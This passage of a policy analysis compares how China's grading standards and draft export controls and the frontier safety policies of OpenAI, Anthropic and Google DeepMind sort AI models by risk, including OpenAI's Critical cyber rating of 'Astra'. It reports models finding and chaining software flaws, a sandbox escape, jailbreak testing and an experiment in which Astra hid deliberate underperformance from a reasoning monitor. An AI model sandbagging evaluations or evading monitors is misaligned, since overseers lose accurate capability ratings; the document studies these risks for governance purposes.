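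Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading. It published a draft on 15 July 2026. Under the draft, developers and operators of AI applications would do the grading themselves. They would first classify an application by where it is used, what task it does and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then grade it by the likelihood and severity of harm.

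| Scheme | Levels | Factors | Who assigns the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Low, moderate, considerable, major, extremely serious | Application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application | Sector regulators adapt the scheme |
| Draft standard (July 2026) | Low, general, relatively serious, major, extraordinarily major | Scenario, task and intelligence for the type; likelihood and severity for the grade | Developers and operators |

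Both schemes grade applications rather than models, so one model can have several grades, or none if it has no application yet. Using a model to draft advertisements would probably be graded low risk, but using the same model to control an electricity substation should be graded much higher, even though the model's abilities are the same.

Capability still matters under the draft. Its appendix lists risks in five domains, including cyber systems and the physical world, and the strictest applicable grade determines the overall level. A general chatbot could therefore get a high grade just because its model might help people attack computer networks. That would depend on the operator knowing about the ability and judging it honestly. China Briefing notes that companies could also design their products around a target grade to avoid more costly obligations. This is good if it leads them to make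 the product safer, but less so if they only change how they describe it.

The draft is a recommended standard and doesn't itself impose duties. According to China Briefing, regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies comply with binding law, and officials could later attach stricter filing or licensing requirements to the higher grades.

Official opinions on AI agents, issued in May 2026, apply graded management to systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The courts have also started to give weight to autonomy. Under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers relative to users.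 The standard is stricter for robots and other physical AI. Courts apply these distinctions after harm has occurred, so they don't determine which models need checking beforehand.

### The ministry's benchmark and the promised law

On 13 July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The centre said current frameworks couldn't meet complex governance needs, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

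The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for filing. The match is probably deliberate, because the same research centre helped to draft that standard. Testers will also try to jailbreak models, which could show whether a model's safeguards hold, but not how much damage the model could do if someone got past them. The announced plan sets no score above which a model would face stricter rules, so it doesn't introduce a tier based on capability.

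On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The government had removed a comprehensive AI law from its legislative agenda in 2025 and relied on standards and narrower rules instead. The promise of faster legislation does not itself create a capability tier. The life-cycle standards could matter more, because standards that apply from the start of development could cover models never offered to the public in mainland China, which the interim measures exempt.

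Legal scholars have circulated their own draft of an AI law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang, Yang and their colleagues, sets out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse. The government may write something quite different.

### Whether filing could become a gate for dangerous models

Compliance Week's *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) presents China's filing system as an existing control on AI releases. Developers need approval before they launch a public service. The American government had to improvise such a control in June, when it used export law to restrict Anthropic's models. Under Article 19 of China's interim measures, developers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and under Article 21 officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct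 violations or the case is serious.

China might not need a new law to add a test for dangerous capabilities. TC260 could revise the national standard to cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and provincial offices could apply it at filing. In Framework 2.0, officials already warn that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

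However, the present system mainly regulates content. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China's main reason for making binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive material. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* similarly finds that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party considers objectionable. It also expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow the standards while they rush to release new models.

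A dangerous model can also pass the content test. One that is excellent at hacking will pass if it reliably refuses to discuss the subject. That may be acceptable for a chatbot on the company's own servers, as long as the safeguards work, but it's much less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away.

In December 2026 the start-up MiniMax said that during testing its new model M4 had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and chained vulnerabilities together to attack the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company restricted some capabilities in the public release. A review meant to stop dangerous models would need to detect these hacking abilities, which questions about socialist values or discrimination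 would not reveal. Testers would have to give the model tools, a practice network and time to work. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's, so the laboratories may not have been ready to run such tests for every important release, let alone for hundreds of filings.

The filing system therefore seems like a useful place for a capability test, but it doesn't have one yet. Even if it did, a developer wouldn't have to show officials a model until it wanted to offer the model to the public in mainland China. The company could use it internally for a year first, or sell access only to foreigners, which falls under China's separate draft export controls.

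## China's draft export controls: models picked by performance

China's draft export controls would cover some models that its domestic filing rules exempt. In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies can't export banned technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones.

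A large model can qualify under the draft's AI entries in three ways, one of which is ranking among the world's ten best. Other entries depend on training data, use or a particular dangerous function. Some press coverage, such as DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), described the AI entries as a rule about rankings, which is only partly right.

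### The tiered scheme reported in July

Officials had considered stricter controls. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led closed-door talks from June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. At that point no rule had been published, and there were only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the restrictions under discussion could have applied to closed models, open-weight models and models not yet released.

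The October draft kept the grading system but removed the top grade for general models. A very capable large model would need an export licence, but the draft bans its export only for some other reason, such as the data it was trained on.

Companies seem to have influenced the draft. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, quotes two lawyers who took part in the discussions. They said officials kept adjusting the criteria for some AI entries over several months to follow the industry, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

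### The criteria in the first annex

The criteria are in the announcement's first annex. The fullest account of them is by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗. Sorted by kind of criterion, the main AI entries are:

| Kind of criterion | What the entry covers | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Scale or rank | Large models with at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
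| Measured performance | Agents that meet set figures for planning, teamwork or tool use | Restricted |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Training data | Models trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| Use | High-performance agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |
| Dangerous function | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Banned |
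| Dangerous function | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Hardware | Some advanced chip designs, and technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips | Restricted |

Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and important data is the class below it. The draft controls cover any model trained on either, even if the model is small and its performance is mediocre.

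A large model needs to meet only one of the three conditions in the first row. The compute condition is the same as South Korea's, but the parameter condition can give a very different result. Take an invented "mixture of experts" model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them on each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the draft's compute threshold and about half the EU's, but the model has enough parameters to qualify if the draft counts inactive ones, as 荣 appears to do. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 45 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so that model would qualify through compute despite having only a fifth as many parameters.

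荣 lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 puts it in the global top ten. The ranking condition can therefore cover a strong model built with relatively little compute, which a compute threshold tends to miss.

The figures for agents look more exact. An agent qualifies if it does any one of these:

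- breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and at least 90 per cent success on the subtasks;
- coordinates at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time a single agent would take and with at least 85 per cent consistency;
- works with at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90 per cent of the time and succeeding at least 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

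These percentages mean little without a set of tasks to measure them on, and 荣's account includes none. The difficulty of the tasks matters because almost any agent can complete 20 easy steps, but hardly any could complete 20 steps of original research. The threshold may also be lower than it sounds. An agent that completes each of 20 subtasks 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole chain only 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, of the time. 荣 thinks that agent products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could all qualify.

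A separate entry covers agents that make fast decisions. An agent must meet all of the entry's conditions, one of which is beating more than 90 per cent of humans on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks the entry is aimed at military technology but notes that it might also cover the engines behind game-playing AI from Tencent and NetEase.

### Which top ten, and who decides

荣 and 玉渊谭天 both report that the draft controls set the cut-off at tenth place, but neither names a ranking or a body that would produce one. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) mentions only "certain world-leading capabilities". 荣 also gives no source for placing DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the top ten.

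The choice of ranking could easily decide whether a model near tenth place is included. One leaderboard might rank models by how much people like their answers, and another by how well they program. If an American company has released four versions of its best model, they could take up four places or one. Models that companies keep for internal use may be better than any on the list, but outsiders can't rank them. A model's position also depends on the date of the ranking, which could be when the company applies for a licence, signs the contract or hands over the technology.

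For now, exporters first decide for themselves whether a technology needs registration, and they can ask the ministries for help, according to the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). An exporter can count a model's parameters and operations from its own records, but two honest companies could choose different leaderboards and reach different conclusions about the same model.

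玉渊谭天 argues that the numerical criteria spare companies from guessing what regulators want. This holds for the 2-trillion-parameter criterion but not for the top-ten criterion, because a developer planning a training run can't know how good its rivals' models will be when it finishes.

### What counts as an export

The draft controls transfers of technology out of China, not sales of services. According to the ministry's answers, a company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API isn't exporting the model. Running a light version on a user's own device isn't an export either. Installing a restricted model abroad is an export, though the company can get an automatic licence if, for example, it uses its own cloud there.

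This is nearly the opposite of the US order against Anthropic in June, which required a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 over the internet. It is much closer to the US rule on model weights that the Trump administration rescinded, which also did not restrict open-weight models.

China's draft exempts open models and other technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that release open models later would get automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), and the ministry says approval would come almost as soon as they file. Automatic licences would also cover joint research using foreign resources, having chips made abroad and work on international standards.

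For the models that 荣 lists, the need for a licence depends more on openness than on size. The already published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, despite having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, is also exempt. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to transfer it.

### Registration and the first cases

The licence requirement will not apply until the catalogue is final, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign entity's ownership or control. The duty also covers deals that were already under way when it took effect. On the form, the exporter must give the technology's sender, recipient, destination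 country and intended use, and the value of the deal.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, according to 玉渊谭天, and had since completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The commentary doesn't name the models or the criterion they met. It was written to reassure people that China wasn't closing the door, so its examples were likely to be cases that went smoothly. Still, two leading companies registered within a week, so registration doesn't seem to have worked as a hidden ban.

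The public could comment on the technologies, the figures and the exemptions until 15 November. The criteria described here come from the October draft, and the final catalogue may set different ones.

### Rank compared with a fixed level

A top-ten cutoff always covers ten models, so nobody has to update it as computing gets cheaper. But a model's rank can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

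Suppose a reliable hacking test scores models from 0 to 100, and any model that scores at least 60 can break into a typical hospital's network without help. Model A scores 70. Between January and July, developers release 13 new models that score at least 60, and five of them score higher than model A.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 70 | 70 |
| Model A's rank | 8th | 13th |
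| Is model A in the top ten? | Yes | No |
| Models that can break into the hospital | 12 | 25 |
| Those outside the top ten | 2 | 15 |

Model A is as good at breaking into hospitals in July as it was in January, but it is no longer in the tier. The rule also misses 15 dangerous models instead of two, so it gets worse at catching them as they become more common. If no model had yet scored 60, the rule would still have picked ten models. A fixed score of 60 would avoid all of these errors, but somebody would have to find and defend the right score, and the number of models needing a licence would keep growing.

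One argument for using rank, even when the aim is to prevent harm, is that the danger depends on the attacker's advantage over the defender, which is relative. By July, the hospital's defenders can use the 12 models that are better than model A, and may have found and repaired the flaws that model A would exploit. The argument is stronger for a well-run bank than for a hospital that takes a year to install updates. It is very weak for biological weapons, because a better model doesn't quickly give everyone immunity to a pathogen that a weaker one helped to make.

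The draft limits the problem by restricting any model that meets at least one of its three conditions. If model A had 2.5 trillion parameters, it would stay restricted after it dropped to 13th place. Rank matters only for efficient models that fall below both of the other thresholds, and those models stop being restricted once enough rivals overtake them. A company could wait a few months and then transfer the same model without a licence.

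The game benchmark in the agent entry suggests a compromise, because it compares agents with people, whose skill at a given game changes slowly. An agent that beats 90 per cent of humans this year will probably still do so next year, however many better agents appear. A rule for large models could similarly compare them with human specialists, for instance at finding software flaws.

### Keeping a lead and preventing misuse

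Whether a relative criterion makes sense depends on what the rule is for. If China wants to keep a technological lead, rank is close to the right measure, because a model that a dozen others have overtaken is no longer much of an advantage. If it wants to prevent misuse, it should judge a model by what it can do, regardless of its rank.

The ministry presents the controls as a safety measure against loss of control and improper spread. It says tools for generating malicious code could threaten critical infrastructure if hostile groups obtained them. This concern seems genuine, since AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing.

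However, the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing misuse, since a tool for writing malicious code can still do harm after a better one exists. The catalogue has been used to protect a lead before. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) reads the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them.

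荣 also links the draft to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. The worry was that a foreign company would acquire Chinese technology, and the registration duty now covers such changes in control.

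The entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery are mainly meant to prevent misuse. The draft bans exports in the first category and only restricts those in the second, presumably because defenders also need to find flaws. The entries on large models, chips and clusters mainly protect a lead in AI, as do the general performance figures for agents. The entries on core data and defence uses are meant to keep state secrets from leaving the country inside a model.

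The exemptions make the large-model entry a weak protection against misuse. A criminal abroad can use a restricted model through its app, or download it once the developer has published the weights under an automatic licence. The entry mostly affects foreign companies that want to buy or license a closed model. It also leaves a large gap in protecting any Chinese lead, because rivals can study whatever Chinese developers publish. The government evidently thinks it is worth accepting this to have the world build on Chinese open models.

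The reach of the controls therefore depends largely on how officials read the two entries on dangerous functions. Many general models can find software flaws, so a broad reading would restrict far more than the ministry's "precise and limited" range of technologies. A narrow reading would cover only tools built for those functions. MiniMax's M4, a general model despite its hacking abilities, would then need a licence only if it was large enough or ranked highly enough. The licence would be automatic if MiniMax published the weights.

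## AI developers: ratings they give their own models

MiniMax itself decided what to leave out of M4's public release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written policies for such decisions. These policies sort models by how dangerous their capabilities are. The company rating a model also wants to sell it, which creates a conflict of interest.

### Risk domains and levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no real precedent. Severe harm here means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

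The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for AI that automates research. It has no cyber threshold, although officials' concern about Anthropic's models in June was their hacking ability.

Google DeepMind calls its levels Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also includes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

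| Developer and level | Cyber | Biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering for a threat without human help |
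| Anthropic, known weapons | No threshold | Significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | No threshold | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as harmful as Covid-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

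OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates matter because if a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, ten small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline also avoids the problem with China's top-ten condition, under which a dangerous model can leave the tier because others have overtaken it.

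### Who decides, and what a rating changes

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders. The decision needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. None of the three gives a regulator or an outside tester a vote on the decision.

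Under its framework, OpenAI can't release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

Anthropic now separates its own promises from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, and says developers should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers couldn't steal or misuse the model. That would probably require security at about the second highest of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic says it can't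 commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before it releases a model that has reached one of its levels. It also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights at each level.

### How the policies changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and dropped the Low and Medium ratings, which it said had played no practical part in its decisions. It made self-improvement a separate category and moved persuasion out of the framework. It also reclassified nuclear and radiological risks as a research topic, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Google DeepMind added an approach to deceptive models in February 2025 and the level for harmful manipulation that September.

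Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in earlier versions of the policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace. The roadmap goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic can still choose to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

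Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since then. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if developers normally triple their compute and improve their algorithms threefold each year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the speed, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

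The July 2026 revision considered a case in which AI tools make research twice as fast but a chip shortage cancels the gain. The overall pace of progress would stay the same, so the second condition would not be met. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. This definition is reasonable, but it means a company could rely heavily on AI to do its research and still be below the threshold. If the chip shortage then ended, progress could speed up quickly.

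### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a level. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, by using a version that rarely refuses, the best available tools and the highest settings. The Safety Advisory Group gets the results in a report. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as tests by human experts. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than relying on the scores alone.

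On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, had produced results too strong to rule out a Critical rating for cyber. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay in Astra's release.

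OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks using known software flaws. Because Astra could have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

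Human experts then directed Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which is supposed to isolate web pages, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. GPT-5.6 Sol had found only some of the parts needed for a browser attack, so OpenAI rated it below Critical.

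On 1 September Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. The published evidence is strong, but it doesn't quite match the definition. A Critical model can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI described complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. The company must have inferred that Astra could break into other systems too, or relied on unpublished results. Inferring this seems sensible, since waiting until a model had broken into dozens of systems would defeat the purpose of a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported test results that supported the rating.

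OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first announcement about Astra's cyber abilities. By then it had trained Astra to refuse 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. So OpenAI can rate a model Critical and still consider it safe enough to sell.

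The rating slowed development, but it's hard to say by how much, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks over the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted ten days later. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, including outside training and tests. It estimated that such monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

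Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it in mid-August, when Astra had possibly already reached Critical. OpenAI could reply that it set stricter controls as soon as it had reason to, and paused whatever didn't meet them. But it had to decide what was safe enough for a Critical model while that model was waiting for release, which a policy written in advance is supposed to prevent.

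OpenAI has since tried to introduce checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, like those for aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and public release. Separate controls matter for a model like Astra, which could do damage from inside the company.

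### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't show that Astra was below Critical. On 1 September, it said it had enough evidence to show that Astra had reached that level. A policy has to specify how to treat models that can't be shown to be either below Critical or at that level, since they may or may not be dangerous.

Rating a model is difficult partly because many tests can rule out a capability level but can't establish that a model has reached it. Suppose making a weapon takes ten difficult steps and a test covers one of them. If the testers did their job well, a model that fails probably can't help much with the whole process, but a model that passes might still fail at the other nine steps. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some of its tests have this limitation. The company has sometimes treated a model as having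 crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge for the High level in biology. One has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Astra scored 55.78 per cent on it, above the warning score of 31 per cent, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get. On a test about fixing errors in common laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.36 per cent, below the warning score of 54 per cent.

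A model trained to refuse dangerous questions can look less knowledgeable than it is, so OpenAI also scored the tests with every refusal counted as a right answer. That raised the virology score to 63.11 per cent and the procedures score to 45.37 per cent, though the procedures score was still below the warning score. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests, so OpenAI rated it High as a precaution, although no one had shown that a novice with Astra's help could make a biological weapon. OpenAI said that studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

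Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models with certain capabilities. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold.

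The reason was a policy change seven months earlier, in October 2024, when Anthropic began requiring a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Without one, the company had to act as if the model might have crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards, much as the EU's presumption at 10^25 operations does.

The precaution works well when the extra safeguards are not too burdensome and developers can still rule out the capability in question for most models, but it becomes less useful as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model clearly more capable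 than Opus 4.5. If developers can't rule out a capability for any new model, the level covers them all and no longer distinguishes the more dangerous ones.

Ruling out a capability also assumes that the model performed as well as it could in testing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect such underperformance if Astra attempted it. This weakens any Astra rating that rules out a capability, but not the Critical rating for cyber, because a working attack on a browser is evidence of ability even if the model was underperforming.

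### Mythos, a restriction without a rating

Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of flaws across major operating systems on its own. Anthropic had no cyber capability level to apply, so the decision appears to have rested on the company's general judgement.

This gave Anthropic more freedom than OpenAI had with Astra. It could respond to what Mythos did without arguing over how many systems counted as "many". But outsiders can't tell what result would make Anthropic restrict its next model, or what would justify a general release. Two months later, the government ordered restrictions on newer Anthropic models, also without publishing criteria.

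OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses in August are hard to compare for the same reason. While OpenAI was holding back Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models might have been safer, or its standard for pausing might have been higher. A common cyber level would at least help distinguish these explanations.

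### Chinese developers

In late 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI uses nearly the same four categories to comply with the EU's code of practice, but also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. "Systemic risk" is also the EU Act's term, so DeepSeek probably had European regulators in mind. China's filing rules would not have led DeepSeek to these categories, because the tests they require mostly concern content.

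MiniMax said its M4 model had broken published cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken before. The company restricted M4 because of what it could do, and planned to offer the withheld abilities to a small number of Chinese research institutions. China's draft export controls would also have covered M4, but because of its size. It has 2.7 trillion parameters, and the draft's threshold is 2 trillion.

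A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it has to be more confident in its tests than OpenAI has to be with Astra. OpenAI can tighten Astra's safeguards for every user the day after it discovers a problem.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 that other developers could use. It sets two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line and a red line. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

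The laboratory tested a range of leading models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4 two months earlier. The yellow line is useful when results are uncertain, because a developer can take moderate precautions without first proving that the model is dangerous. But the framework is voluntary, so it's less clear who would make a Chinese company stop at a red line.

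### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The best argument for self-assessment is that a developer can test a model before it's finished, remove its refusals and see its full reasoning. The European Commission, by contrast, may not learn about a small but dangerous model until after its release. OpenAI noticed the change in Astra within days and acted the next morning.

Some ratings also depend on information that only the developer has. OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement. At High, a model has as much effect, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra's rating is surprising because the model can find new ways into a hardened operating system. The rating may still be right, since fixing a browser flaw and speeding up a research programme are different skills, but outsiders can't observe how much faster OpenAI's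 researchers work.

A lower rating lets a company release a model sooner and spend less on safeguards. This doesn't prove that companies cheat, and OpenAI spent time and money because of Astra's rating. A high rating can also be good publicity, since calling a model "too powerful to release" makes it sound impressive. But the commercial pressure is greatest in uncertain cases, where the tests leave the most room for judgement.

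Developers can also easily change a requirement just before they have to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk from weapons, because a jailbreak available to thousands of users was a more likely route.

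Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes each new version with a list of what changed. In 2024 it disclosed that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were correct.

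External review is the strongest outside check on Anthropic, and it depends partly on Anthropic's own rating of its models. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic decides that no model has crossed the threshold, this requirement doesn't apply, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for a review.

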